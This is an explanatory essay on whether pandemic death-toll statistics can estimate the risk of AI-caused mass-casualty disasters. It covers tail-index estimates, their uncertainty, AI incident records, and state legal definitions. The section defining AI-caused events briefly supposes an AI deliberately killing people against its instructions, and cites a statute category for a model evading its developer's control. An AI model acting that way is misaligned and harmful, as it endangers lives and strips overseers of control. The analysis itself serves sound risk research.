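# Can the death tolls of past pandemics tell us how deadly AI-caused disasters could be?

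## What would it mean to apply a pandemic tail index to AI?

The tail index of a class of disasters, written α, measures how fast the probability of an event falls as its death toll grows. When α is small, the largest events are only somewhat rarer than mid-sized ones, and a few of them account for most of the deaths. Statisticians have estimated α for pandemics, wars and other disasters. Some writers on AI risk have borrowed one of these estimates to judge how likely an AI-caused disaster that kills millions is, compared with one that kills hundreds.

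People apply a pandemic tail index to AI because AI disasters have no comparable historical record and pandemics do. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics and pandemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll is 76,000 deaths. The average is 4.9 million, more than sixty times as high, because a few plagues killed tens of millions. It is far from obvious that a tail index estimated from these outbreaks applies to AI, and the answer depends a good deal on what "applies" means.

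### The AI record so far

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of harms from AI, takes reports from the public and experts. Its entry numbers had reached 1697 by September 2026. The newest entries that month included a medical transcription tool that added a false claim of drug use to a patient's record and a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 of these incidents using severity ratings from researchers at MIT. The ratings rank incidents from 0 to 5, but Giudici and colleagues stress that the steps between levels can't be assumed to be equal. A tail index depends on ratios, such as ten or a hundred times as many deaths, so nobody can compute one from ranks. Nor does any government agency, international watchdog or industry group keep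 a public database of deaths attributable to AI, according to the Milwaukee Independent, a news site.

A few cases come closer to mass death, but each is hard to classify. The incident data cover automated systems in general, so they include a 2018 case that harmed an airliner's passengers and crew, though many people would not call the system AI. In 2026, during the opening US attack on Iran, American forces bombed an elementary school in Minab. The strike killed 150 people, according to Reason's *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026). Some journalists at first suspected an AI targeting system, but later leaks pointed to human negligence. An entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attributes more than 160 civilian deaths in Iran, apparently in the same strike, to an AI-enabled error in target recognition. The monitor draws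 on news articles and does not represent the OECD's official view. The two accounts differ on the death toll and, more seriously, on whether the strike belongs in a record of AI incidents.

Lawsuit counts can't substitute for a record of deadly events, because one event can lead to many suits. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reported thirty new suits over the company's alleged role in a single event, the school massacre at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. So far the AI record contains only a few disputed cases, which is not enough to fit a curve.

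### What the index measures

In a power law distribution, the probability that an event kills at least x people is proportional to x^−α. Raising x tenfold multiplies this probability by 10^−α, whatever the starting value of x. When α = 1, that factor is a tenth, so if one event in five kills at least 10,000 people, one in fifty kills at least 100,000 and one in five hundred kills at least a million.

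When one event is much larger than another, a modest difference in α has a large effect on their relative probability. The table gives the larger event's probability as a share of the smaller one's.

| α | Ten times the deaths | A thousand times the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 63 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Some papers instead report the shape parameter ξ, which is 1/α, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb estimate ξ = 1.62 for pandemics, which corresponds to an α of about 0.62.

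Death tolls seldom follow a power law down to the smallest events. Analysts therefore choose a threshold and fit the curve only to events with tolls above it. Cirillo and Taleb set theirs at around 200,000 deaths, which kept 25 of their 72 events.

When α is 1 or less, a power law has an infinite mean. At α = 1, tolls between 100,000 and a million are a tenth as probable as tolls between 10,000 and 100,000 but ten times as deadly, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean. Each further tenfold range adds that amount again, without end. When α is below 1, each range adds more than the last. The average of a sample therefore never settles, because it jumps whenever a new largest event arrives. Real tolls have a ceiling, since no disease can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb call the mean "apparently" infinite. Even with that ceiling, the average of past tolls is a poor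 guide to the risk.

### Severity without frequency

Risk analysts separate frequency, which is how often events happen, from severity, which is how many people die in an event once it happens. The tail index describes only severity. To get from an index to a probability, one also needs a rate. Write u for the threshold and λ for the number of events per year that exceed it. Under a power law, the yearly rate of events with at least x deaths is

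λ × (x/u)^−α

Suppose, for illustration, that the tail index α is 0.6 and the threshold is 1,000 deaths. One in 63 events above the threshold then reaches a million deaths. An event that large comes about every 63 years if AI events above the threshold happen once a year, and about every 6,300 years if they happen once a century. The risk differs by a factor of a hundred even though the index is the same.

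Cirillo and Taleb's formula for pandemics has the same two parts. They estimate the probability that an event passes the threshold from the share of recorded events above it, then multiply that probability by a curve for how far the toll exceeds the threshold. The curve, a generalised Pareto distribution, also contains a scale parameter β, measured in deaths, that governs how soon the power-law decline sets in. Taking only α from their work therefore omits both the probability of passing the threshold and the scale.

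Pandemic history cannot supply the missing rate for AI, because the frequency of pandemics depends on how often new pathogens reach people and spread among them. The frequency of AI disasters depends on how many systems are in use, what they control and what safeguards surround them, all of which change from year to year. Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, states that incidents per unit of usage appear to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident appear to be rising.

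A valid index would still be useful. A regulator could use it to estimate how much rarer very large events are than large ones, and could combine that comparison with an event rate from another source.

### What "transfer" can mean

People who suggest that the pandemic pattern applies to AI may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most modest claim is that AI death tolls are also heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are much likelier than a bell curve would suggest and a few of them dominate the total. There are some reasons to expect this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts a 2022 dispute over a refund policy that an airline's chatbot had invented with the wrongful-death suits of 2026, and concludes that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. This is a conditional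 forecast about insurance losses, only some of which come from deaths. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) models a quantity that controls an AI system's behaviour and fluctuates at random near a critical point, where crossing that point produces a sudden jump. He shows when the probability of such a jump corresponds closely to the tail of the damage distribution. But Perrier acknowledges a "dearth of empirical data on AI risk", so his model shows a possible mechanism, and it remains an open question whether real systems have it.

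A more demanding claim is that AI death tolls follow a power law, which a heavy tail alone does not guarantee. The log-normal distribution, whose logarithm is bell-shaped, also has a heavy tail and can look like a power law over a limited range. If one standard deviation of a log-normal is a factor of ten, moving from the median toll to ten times the median divides the probability of a larger toll by about three. The next tenfold step divides it by about seven, and the one after that by about seventeen. An analyst who saw only the first step would infer an α of about 0.5 and, by extrapolating, overstate the chance of a toll more than a thousand times the median by a factor of about twelve. To even try to tell the two curves apart, statisticians would need death tolls from many AI events, and they have only ranks and a few contested cases.

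Applying the pandemic tail index to AI requires the still stronger assumption that AI death tolls follow a power law with the same α as pandemics. A roughly similar α is not enough, because raising α from 0.6 to 1 makes a thousandfold larger event about sixteen times less likely relative to the smaller one. Cirillo and Taleb name war casualties and operational losses (the losses firms suffer from internal failures and mishaps) as the only other phenomena they know to be as wild as pandemic deaths. This is decent evidence that very different processes can produce the same general kind of tail, but it gives no reason to expect that AI disasters, almost none of which have been observed, would share the pandemic α.

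### The choice of reference class

Applying a pandemic tail index to AI raises an older problem, which is how to choose the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of a car insurer, who might count all drivers in the same city or narrow the set by age and type of car. No rule identifies the correct set. This matters little for car accidents, because the estimates might vary by something like 20% between data sets. The choice matters more for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock observed that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Each of these classes could suggest a different probability.

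Tetlock defends using reference classes even for apparent one-offs such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, but AI as Normal Technology holds that human extinction through AI has no usable reference class. The essay rejects accidents with mass deaths as a class for global catastrophe, arguing that they provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

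The objection is persuasive for extinction but weaker for smaller disasters. An AI-caused event with a few hundred deaths could resemble industrial accidents or software failures that people understand fairly well. But hardly anyone needs a pandemic tail index for events of that size. A borrowed α is most appealing for estimating the risk of the largest disasters, where the objection is strongest.

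Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and use them to infer the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. They can do this because asteroids are purely physical and a model connects the energy of an impact with its frequency. AI as Normal Technology argues more generally that a forecast's accuracy depends on how similar the process behind the new event is to the process behind the old ones. Pandemics and AI disasters may both kill a great many people, but a pandemic α applies to AI only if small AI incidents grow into large ones through a process similar to the one that turns small outbreaks into pandemics.

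### What counts as an AI-caused mass-casualty event

An event here means all the deaths that trace back to one cause, such as one pathogen's outbreak or one fault in an AI model. In an AI-caused mass-casualty event, an AI system's action, failure or assistance is a main cause of many deaths. Two American states have specified how many deaths count as "many".

California did so in Senate Bill 53. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025),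 or RAISE Act, originally set a higher threshold for "critical harm", at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured. An earlier draft of the Californian bill set a similar threshold of more than 100, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the New York act in March 2026, and the two states now share a definition, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amending text on the New York State Senate's website uses "more than fifty people". The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

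More than fifty deaths is therefore a sensible floor, although the statutes also count serious injuries, so an incident can qualify without any deaths. Cirillo and Taleb fit their tail index only above 200,000 deaths, 4,000 times that floor, and an index fitted above a threshold doesn't describe the distribution below it. Even if the pandemic α applied perfectly to AI, a regulator couldn't use it to estimate how much rarer a 5,000-death incident is than a 50-death one.

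An AI system can be a main cause of a disaster in different ways. In an AI failure, the system makes an error that causes harm neither it nor any person was pursuing, as when software mistakes a school for a military building. In deliberate action by an AI, the system pursues a course of action that kills people, either without being instructed to or against its instructions. In human misuse, a person intends the deaths and the AI assists. The AI Incident Database lists a small-scale example of misuse, a knife attack on three young boys in Zürich that the attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan.

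The statutes cover these cases unevenly. California's definition applies only where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or engages without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. Weapons help is misuse, and the other categories seem mostly to describe deliberate action. A malfunction that killed sixty hospital patients would not clearly fit any of these, even though the legislature's findings mention malfunctions. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include many military uses. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, but these limits mean the summaries will not be a full record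 of AI-caused deaths.

Mixing the routes together also creates a statistical problem. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Incident overview* classes about half of all reported incidents as intentional, but warns that reporting is voluntary and that a language model does the classifying. If failure, deliberate action and misuse each have their own tail index, the route with the smallest α will dominate among the very largest events, however rare it is among the small ones. The pandemic record is most relevant when someone uses AI to make and release a contagious pathogen, because the deaths would then come from an epidemic. When a faulty update or a misread target causes the deaths, no pathogen spreads, so the case for a pandemic index has to rest on some other similarity.

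## What tail index do the pandemic records give, and how firm is it?

The best-known estimate of the pandemic tail index (α) is Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62. Other analyses of epidemic death tolls give values from 0.34 to more than 1, mostly because they differ on how large an epidemic must be to count as part of the tail. Any estimate that uses the index carries this uncertainty too. If α is 0.34, about one in five epidemics that kill a million people go on to kill 100 million. If α is 1.66, roughly the top of Cirillo and Taleb's margin of error, about one in two thousand do.

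### From 72 death tolls to 0.62

Cirillo and Taleb's table runs from the plague of Athens to the first months of COVID-19. It gives a lowest, an average and a highest estimate of each epidemic's death toll, and the main fit uses the averages. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for nearly two-fifths of all deaths in the table.

Before fitting a curve, Cirillo and Taleb checked whether a power law was plausible. They added up the epidemics' death tolls one at a time and tracked what share of the running total came from the deadliest epidemic so far. If the mean is finite, this share should shrink towards zero as more epidemics are added, but it didn't. They also raised a threshold step by step and measured the average amount by which larger tolls exceeded it. Under a power law, this average should rise in a straight line as the threshold rises, and it roughly did once they left out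 the three most extreme points. The tolls also fell roughly along a straight line when plotted on two logarithmic axes, though they note that a distribution without a power-law tail can produce such a line too.

The curve they then fitted, the generalised Pareto distribution, gives the probability that an epidemic above the threshold u kills more than x people:

(1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

The best fit has ξ = 1.62 and a scale β of about 1.17 million deaths. The curve is close to a power law only where the death toll exceeds the threshold u by much more than β/ξ, or about 725,000 deaths. So α mostly describes epidemics that killed well over a million people. Although 25 epidemics passed the threshold, only 18 in the table killed at least a million.

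With so few events, the margin of error is wide. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, which gives a rough 95% range of 0.60 to 2.64 for ξ and about 0.4 to 1.7 for α. The mean is infinite only if ξ is at least 1, and the estimate is just 1.2 standard errors above 1. Statisticians usually want about two before they treat a difference as established. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data from the upper tail could make the mean finite, but they prefer to treat it as infinite because of their graphical checks. Their claim that the variance would be infinite in any case is better supported, because it requires only that α be below 2, and the whole rough range is.

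A simpler method makes the role of the threshold easier to see. The Hill estimator, which Cirillo and Taleb use as another check, takes the natural logarithm of each toll divided by the threshold and averages the results. The average is an estimate of ξ. Unlike the generalised Pareto fit, the Hill estimator assumes that the power law starts right at the threshold. Applying it to the average tolls in their table gives these values:

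| Threshold (deaths) | Epidemics at or above it | α |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 44 | 0.34 |
| 200,000 | 25 | 0.40 |
| 1 million | 18 | 0.62 |
| 10 million | 6 | 0.76 |
| 30 million | 4 | 1.4 |

The estimate at a threshold of one million matches Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62 partly by luck. Historical death tolls tend to be round numbers, and four of the 18 are exactly one million. Raising the threshold by one death removes those four and lowers α to 0.48.

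### A log-normal fits about as well

In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) reanalyzed the same 72 tolls and found the same drift. His power-law fit gives an α of 0.34, which rises to 0.45 and eventually above 1 as the threshold goes up. If the tail followed a power law, the estimate should level off once the threshold is high enough. The continued rise suggests that the tail falls off faster at higher tolls, but it could also be noise, since only a handful of events exceed the highest thresholds.

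A log-normal distribution gets steeper in this way. In the one Corral fitted, the natural logarithm of the toll has a mean of 10.43 and a standard deviation of 3.60, so one standard deviation multiplies the toll by about 37. The slope of this curve at a single point, treated as α, is about 0.3 at 200,000 deaths, 0.4 at a million and 0.7 at 100 million. Corral simulated death tolls from the log-normal and could not distinguish their statistics from those of the real record. A formal comparison favoured the power law over the log-normal only when he restricted it to the 21 largest epidemics, those with at least 600,000 deaths in Cirillo and Taleb's table.

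Corral accepts that the data are compatible with a power law and offers theoretical reasons to expect one, but he finds the evidence inconclusive. He does not conclude that pandemics are log-normal either. This seems right, because a test that depends on 21 events can't give strong evidence for or against a power law.

Cirillo and Taleb do not appear to have answered Corral directly. The closest thing to a reply is Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo's *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which responds to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis. It repeats that α is below 1 and describes the log-normal as having milder tails than the power law "which has been shown to represent pandemics". It also makes an argument relevant to Corral's point, that averages of heavy-tailed data settle very slowly but estimates of the tail index settle much faster. A modest number of extreme events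 can therefore be enough to estimate the index.

Twenty-five events are enough to rule out anything like a bell curve, but they leave a standard error of about a third of the estimate, which is too large to separate a tail index (α) of 0.5 from one of 1. Taleb and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the tail is a reason for more caution. That may be good advice for a government facing a new virus, but it doesn't help estimate α.

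### What each curve implies for the largest pandemics

The disagreement is easier to judge as probabilities. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, the table shows the probability under each curve that the final toll passes 100 million or a billion.

| Curve | Passes 100 million | Passes 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Power law, α = 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.014 |
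| Cirillo and Taleb's full fit | 0.075 | 0.018 |
| Corral's log-normal | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Power law, α = 1.66 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Share of the 18 recorded epidemics | 0.06 (one) | 0 |

Corral's log-normal and Cirillo and Taleb's full fit give almost the same chance that a pandemic kills more than 100 million people, and both are close to the share of recorded pandemics that did. At a billion deaths, the two estimates still differ by a factor of only about 1.5. The choice between a power law and a log-normal therefore makes little practical difference for pandemics, because the curves differ mainly at tolls close to or above the number of people alive.

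The value of α makes far more difference. Raising it from 0.34 to 1.66 cuts the chance of passing 100 million deaths by a factor of more than 400. This somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because a generalised Pareto fit with a larger α normally also has a larger scale β, which offsets part of the change. If α is 1.66 and β is at the top of its 95% range, the probability rises from 0.0005 to about 0.005. The highest and lowest probabilities still differ by a factor of about 40.

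The full fit also gives a slightly higher value (0.075) than the plain power law with the same α (0.06), because the full curve is still bending at a million deaths. The gap would be much wider for smaller events.

### Errors and gaps in the record

Nobody counted the victims of the Black Death. According to Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023), earlier societies lacked the records of cases and deaths needed to assess the true toll. Many of the figures in Cirillo and Taleb's table are later reconstructions, and most came through Wikipedia's list of epidemics, as Corral (2024) notes in *Moments of undersampled distributions*.

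Cirillo and Taleb tested how much such errors matter. They made 10,000 copies of the data, changed every toll at random by up to 20% in either direction, and refitted the curve each time. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1 in every copy, with an average of 1.62 and a standard deviation of 0.10. They then made another 10,000 copies, removing between one and seven epidemics at random from each, and the mean again appeared infinite in every copy.

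These tests are less demanding than they sound. The ranges in the table are much wider than 20%. For example, the plague of Justinian killed between 25 million and 100 million people, and the Spanish flu between 17 million and 100 million. Random errors in many tolls also tend to cancel out, but a shared bias, such as a habit of exaggerating the worst plagues, would not. Still, errors in the death tolls seem to be a smaller problem than the choice of threshold. With a threshold of one million, the Hill estimator gives an α of 0.73 using the lowest estimate for every epidemic and 0.56 using the highest. Moving the threshold changes α by more than this difference of 0.17.

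Missing epidemics may be a bigger problem, and Corral lists gaps in the record among the limits of the data. The table contains only eleven epidemics that began before 1485, but at least eleven from the years since 2008, most with fewer than 12,000 deaths. It has none between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of the 730s and the Black Death, which it dates from 1331, and it is hard to believe that no epidemic killed a thousand people in those six centuries. Chroniclers recorded the catastrophes, but many smaller outbreaks left no usable count.

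If this selection leaves out small and medium-sized epidemics but keeps the largest, the largest make up a bigger share of the records than they did of actual epidemics, so the estimate of α comes out too low. This bias should be greatest at low thresholds and shrink as the threshold rises, which would make α rise as it does in Corral's analysis. A log-normal tail would produce the same rise. We can't tell from the 72 tolls alone how much of the rise comes from missing epidemics and how much from the true shape of the tail.

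### COVID-19's final toll

When Cirillo and Taleb compiled their data in April 2020, they entered COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths. This was below their threshold, so the pandemic that prompted their paper had almost no influence on the shape of the tail. COVID-19 has since become one of the deadliest events in the table. *Universal behavior of the Covid-19 tails* (2024) puts the toll at more than seven million by the end of 2023. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, give a range of 7 to 13 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years.

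No one seems to have published a refit of Cirillo and Taleb's curve with COVID-19's final toll. A rough check suggests that a refit would change little. Adding COVID-19 at seven million deaths lowers the Hill estimate of α for tolls above one million from 0.62 to 0.61, and adding it at 13 million lowers the estimate to 0.60. The change is small because α depends on the ratios between large tolls, and COVID-19's toll falls in the middle of the existing 18. With COVID-19 included, one of the 19 epidemics that killed more than a million people killed more than 100 million.

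Some later papers that mention COVID-19 and heavy tails together don't give an index for how pandemics differ from one another in size. *Heavy-tailed distributions of confirmed COVID-19 cases and deaths in spatiotemporal space* looks at how cases and deaths varied between places and times within the one pandemic. *Universal behavior of the Covid-19 tails* fits a power law to the decline in deaths over time. Exponents in this literature are also not always α. The *spatiotemporal* paper writes its power law for the probability density, which is the probability near a given value, while α describes the probability of exceeding a value. The density exponent is larger than α by exactly 1, so mistaking it for α would make the tail seem much thinner than it is.

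### Deaths per head and per year since 1600

A larger data set appears at first to confirm the tail index of 0.62. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and found a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.71. They had death tolls and durations for 182 of them. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people, and for the remaining 105 they had only the dates.

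But the exponent describes intensity, which Marani and colleagues define as an epidemic's deaths divided by the world population when it began and by its length in years. Dividing by length can greatly change how epidemics compare. In Cirillo and Taleb's table, the Spanish flu killed about three times as many people as the third plague pandemic, but more than a hundred times as many per year, because the plague pandemic lasted from 1855 to 1960. Converting an exponent for intensity into one for total deaths requires knowing how size and duration vary together, which Marani and colleagues don't estimate. Their 0.71 therefore can't serve as a second measurement of Cirillo and Taleb's α, even though the numbers are close.

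The two groups also selected their events differently. Marani and colleagues wanted to describe how diseases behave without medical intervention, so they left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended. They also left out epidemics that were still active, such as HIV/AIDS and COVID-19, and excluded everything after 1945 from the severity fit because it is hard to establish how modern epidemics ended worldwide. They merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease, including several European plagues, whereas Cirillo and Taleb counted the plagues of Seville, Naples and London separately.

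For the quantity it measures, the 0.71 is better supported than the 0.62. It comes from more events, and it held up when Marani and colleagues varied each recorded intensity by up to 50%. It also stayed the same as they moved the threshold over a fortyfold range, from 0.0005 to 0.02 deaths per thousand people per year. But that range is far below the intensity of the great pandemics, such as COVID-19, at about 0.33, and the Spanish flu, at 5.7. The uncertainty grows quickly at higher thresholds, as it does in the smaller data set.

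*Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) changed this paper's probabilities but not its exponent. The original estimate was that an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu would now occur about once in 400 years, and the corrected estimate is about once in 880 years. The estimated chance of living through a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 might have been without restrictions fell from 38% to 17%.

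### The cap at the world's population

A power law with an α below 1 gives some probability to death tolls larger than the human population. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by transforming the tolls before they fit the curve. If y is the real toll, L the smallest toll under study and H the world population of 7.7 billion, the transformed toll is

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

The transformation hardly changes the toll of any epidemic on record. The Black Death goes from 137.5 million deaths to about 138.7 million. But a toll of half the world's population becomes about 5.3 billion, and the transformed toll grows without limit as the real one approaches the whole population. The generalised Pareto distribution is fitted to the transformed tolls, which have no ceiling, and the result is then converted back to real tolls, which can't exceed 7.7 billion.

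This gives a finite average, called the shadow mean. For epidemics above the threshold, it is 20.1 million deaths, while the 25 recorded tolls average 13.9 million. The difference estimates how much the recorded average leaves out because the worst possible pandemics haven't happened. With the smaller epidemics included, the recorded average is 4.9 million and the shadow mean is 7 million.

Corral objects that nothing about disease justifies this transformation. He simulated 20 million draws from a power law with an α of 0.62, starting at 200,000 deaths, and imposed the population limit in different ways. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation gave a mean of 26.5 million deaths. This is higher than their own 20.1 million because Corral used a plain power law and a population of 8 billion. Cutting the power law off abruptly at 8 billion gave a mean of 18.3 million. Variants of the same transformation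 gave means from 3.9 million to 20.7 million, and curves that fade out gradually gave means from 2.7 million to 21.4 million.

Oddly, an abrupt cut-off produces a lower mean than a transformation meant to be smooth. Corral explains that the transformation takes the probability that the power law had assigned to tolls above the world population and moves it to tolls just below. In his simplified version, about one in 700 epidemics that pass 200,000 deaths would kill practically everyone, and this possibility alone adds about 11 million deaths to the mean. Corral sees no reason to make near-total extinction that likely. He also argues that the world population is a poor upper limit, since an epidemic normally ends before reaching everyone.

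Corral argues more broadly that the record cannot show which limit is correct, because the abrupt cut-off and Cirillo and Taleb's transformation give nearly identical curves up to about a billion deaths. If α is 0.62, a set of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one that large. An average computed this way therefore depends mostly on which limit the analyst chooses, and Corral concludes that calculating one is pointless.

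*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* uses computer simulations of outbreaks to estimate that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. This annual figure isn't directly comparable with the 20.1 million per event, but it too must depend on the simulations' assumptions about outbreaks worse than any yet seen.

Corral's criticism undermines the shadow mean but not the tail index. The transformation barely changes the recorded tolls, so α comes out the same with or without it. The criticism therefore doesn't affect the use of 0.62 for another kind of disaster, but it does affect the use of the 20.1 million figure or its ratio to the recorded average.

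### Extrapolating to extinction

These fits are unreliable when extended to the largest death tolls, as Grilo (2024) shows in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*. Grilo used data from Marani and colleagues to estimate the share of humanity that epidemics killed in each year from 1500 to 2023. He fitted a power law to all 524 years, then to smaller and smaller sets of the worst years, down to the worst two, and extended each line to the point where everyone dies.

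| Lowest yearly death share included in the fit | Yearly probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.202% | 0.0206% |
| 1.31% | 0.0823% |
| 7.30% | 0.0000976% |
| 7.39% | 0.00107% |
| 10.1% | 1.46 × 10^−34 |

Raising the threshold from 7.30% to 7.39% makes the estimated probability of extinction about eleven times as high, but raising it to 10.1% makes the estimate practically zero. The near-zero estimate comes from a line through two points, the deaths of 10.1% of humanity in 1519 and 10.3% in 1520. Because the two values are almost equal, the line is nearly vertical and implies a tail index (α) above 30. Grilo thinks the most extreme years deserve the most weight, but accepts that two years are far too few to support a conclusion.

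The yearly data points are also less independent than their number suggests, because Grilo spread each epidemic's deaths evenly over its duration, so a long epidemic appears several times. The four years just below the top two are 1545 to 1548, all dominated by deaths in the Americas. The extreme values also depend heavily on a correction for missing deaths. Grilo had no estimates of under-reporting for epidemics and reused some from a data set on wars. These estimates imply that the records include only about 6% of deaths in 1520, so the correction multiplies that year's recorded toll by nearly sixteen.

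A commenter who had analysed the same data differently objected to the straight line itself, because the data contain fewer of the most severe pandemics than a pure power law would predict. A power law with a cut-off fits well and makes extreme tolls much less likely. Grilo replied that he had not meant to present the power law as correct, only as worth considering. He guesses that the yearly probability of extinction from a natural pandemic is below 10^−10, which is nearly ten thousand times lower than any figure in the table except the one based on two years.

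## Are pandemics really natural and independent of one another?

If a thousand copies of one AI system fail together, the fair comparison is with the deaths within one pandemic, which are also far from independent. One objection to using a pandemic index for AI is that pandemics are natural and strike one at a time, while copies of an AI system share their flaws and can fail together. That objection compares separate pandemics with copies of a single system.

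### Dependence within an event and between events

Deaths within an event are dependent when they share a cause or one leads to another. Events are dependent when one outbreak changes the likelihood or size of the next, or when something else, such as a war, sets off several outbreaks.

Pandemic death tolls have a heavy tail because the deaths are linked. If a million people each had an independent 1% chance of dying in a given year, the toll would nearly always fall between 9,700 and 10,300. Cirillo and Taleb therefore warn against comparing epidemics, in which infections multiply, with car accidents or falls from ladders.

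Their check for a finite mean and the standard theorem behind the generalised Pareto fit both assume that the death tolls of different epidemics are independent draws from one distribution. Neither assumes anything about how deaths within an epidemic relate to each other. So the tendency of AI copies to fail together does not rule out using pandemics as an index for AI disasters. A fault that strikes a thousand places or services using the same AI system resembles a single pandemic that reaches a thousand towns.

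The harms within a single event can be linked by a shared cause or by contagion, and a 1955 vaccine accident involved both. That April, Cutter Laboratories, a Californian manufacturer, shipped polio vaccine that still contained live virus. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, report that about 120,000 contaminated doses went mainly to schoolchildren. The manufacturing fault caused a first wave of cases among the vaccinated, which peaked about a week after vaccination. Contagion then caused a second wave among their families and contacts, which peaked about two weeks later. The accident paralysed 164 people and killed ten. A faulty update that reaches many AI deployments at once is more like the first wave, because nothing has to spread from one deployment to another.

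### What counts as one event

Whether a set of failures counts as one event or many depends on how the analyst defines an event. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, a prediction market question, counts deaths together only if they have the same source, "such as a glitch, misfire or AI attack". If one glitch kills people over several months, all of those deaths belong to one disaster. Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* instead adds up incidents from different AI systems if they happen within 365 days. Ten unrelated accidents in one year that killed 100,000 people each would reach a million deaths under the 365-day rule, but would count as ten separate disasters under the same-source rule.

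Only the same-source rule makes AI events comparable with pandemics. Suppose a fault in a medical AI model kills ten patients in each of 1,000 hospitals. This is one event with 10,000 deaths if counted by source, but 1,000 events with ten deaths each if counted by hospital. An analyst who fitted a curve to the hospital counts would find a thin tail, and would badly underestimate the risk unless they separately accounted for hospitals failing together.

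Epidemics are also hard to divide into separate events. Cirillo and Taleb's table lists six cholera pandemics between 1816 and 1923 as separate events, along with an 1853 epidemic in Copenhagen that took place during the third pandemic. It lists the plague pandemic of 1855 to 1960 as one event, but also lists plague in China from 1910 to 1912 separately. Marani and colleagues merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease, which prevents double counting. But this rule can also merge unconnected outbreaks on different continents, and can split a single chain of infection if nobody recorded it for a year or two.

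Regrouping the epidemics changes the tail index (α) only a little. Merging the six cholera pandemics into one event, and the three great epidemics of sixteenth-century Mexico into another, lowers the Hill estimate for tolls of at least a million from 0.62 to 0.57. Counting AI failures by deployment would distort the estimate far more than anything in the epidemic record does, because no event's toll could then exceed the number of people that one deployment can kill.

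### Do epidemics come in clusters?

The Mexican epidemics are probably the clearest case of large outbreaks with a shared background. Smallpox killed about 6.5 million people in 1520, the year after the Spanish invasion began. Cocoliztli, a disease whose identity is still uncertain, killed about 10 million from 1545 to 1548 and another 2.25 million from 1576 to 1580. All three epidemics followed the invasion, which brought new pathogens and disrupted how people lived, so it would be odd to treat them as independent.

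Famine and war have also set off or worsened epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb's table includes the plague outbreak of the Great Northern War, which killed about 192,000 people, and the typhus that people fleeing the Irish famine brought to Canada in 1847. The Spanish flu spread during and after the First World War. Hunger in a cooling climate may have weakened Europeans before the Black Death.

Successive cholera pandemics have come from the same region. Orata, Keim and Boucher (2014), in *The 2010 Cholera Outbreak in Haiti*, count seven since 1817, when the disease first spread beyond the Indian subcontinent. Studies of bacterial genomes have traced its repeated spread from South Asia.

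A man-made source can also link outbreaks. Venezuelan equine encephalitis is a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people. Dhawan and colleagues describe how investigators traced many of its outbreaks between the late 1930s and early 1970s to veterinary vaccines that still contained live virus. The vaccines all derived from one strain isolated in 1938. After producers switched to a weakened strain in 1973, major outbreaks among horses stopped for nearly twenty years. Under a same-source rule, one could argue that these outbreaks were a single event lasting three decades.

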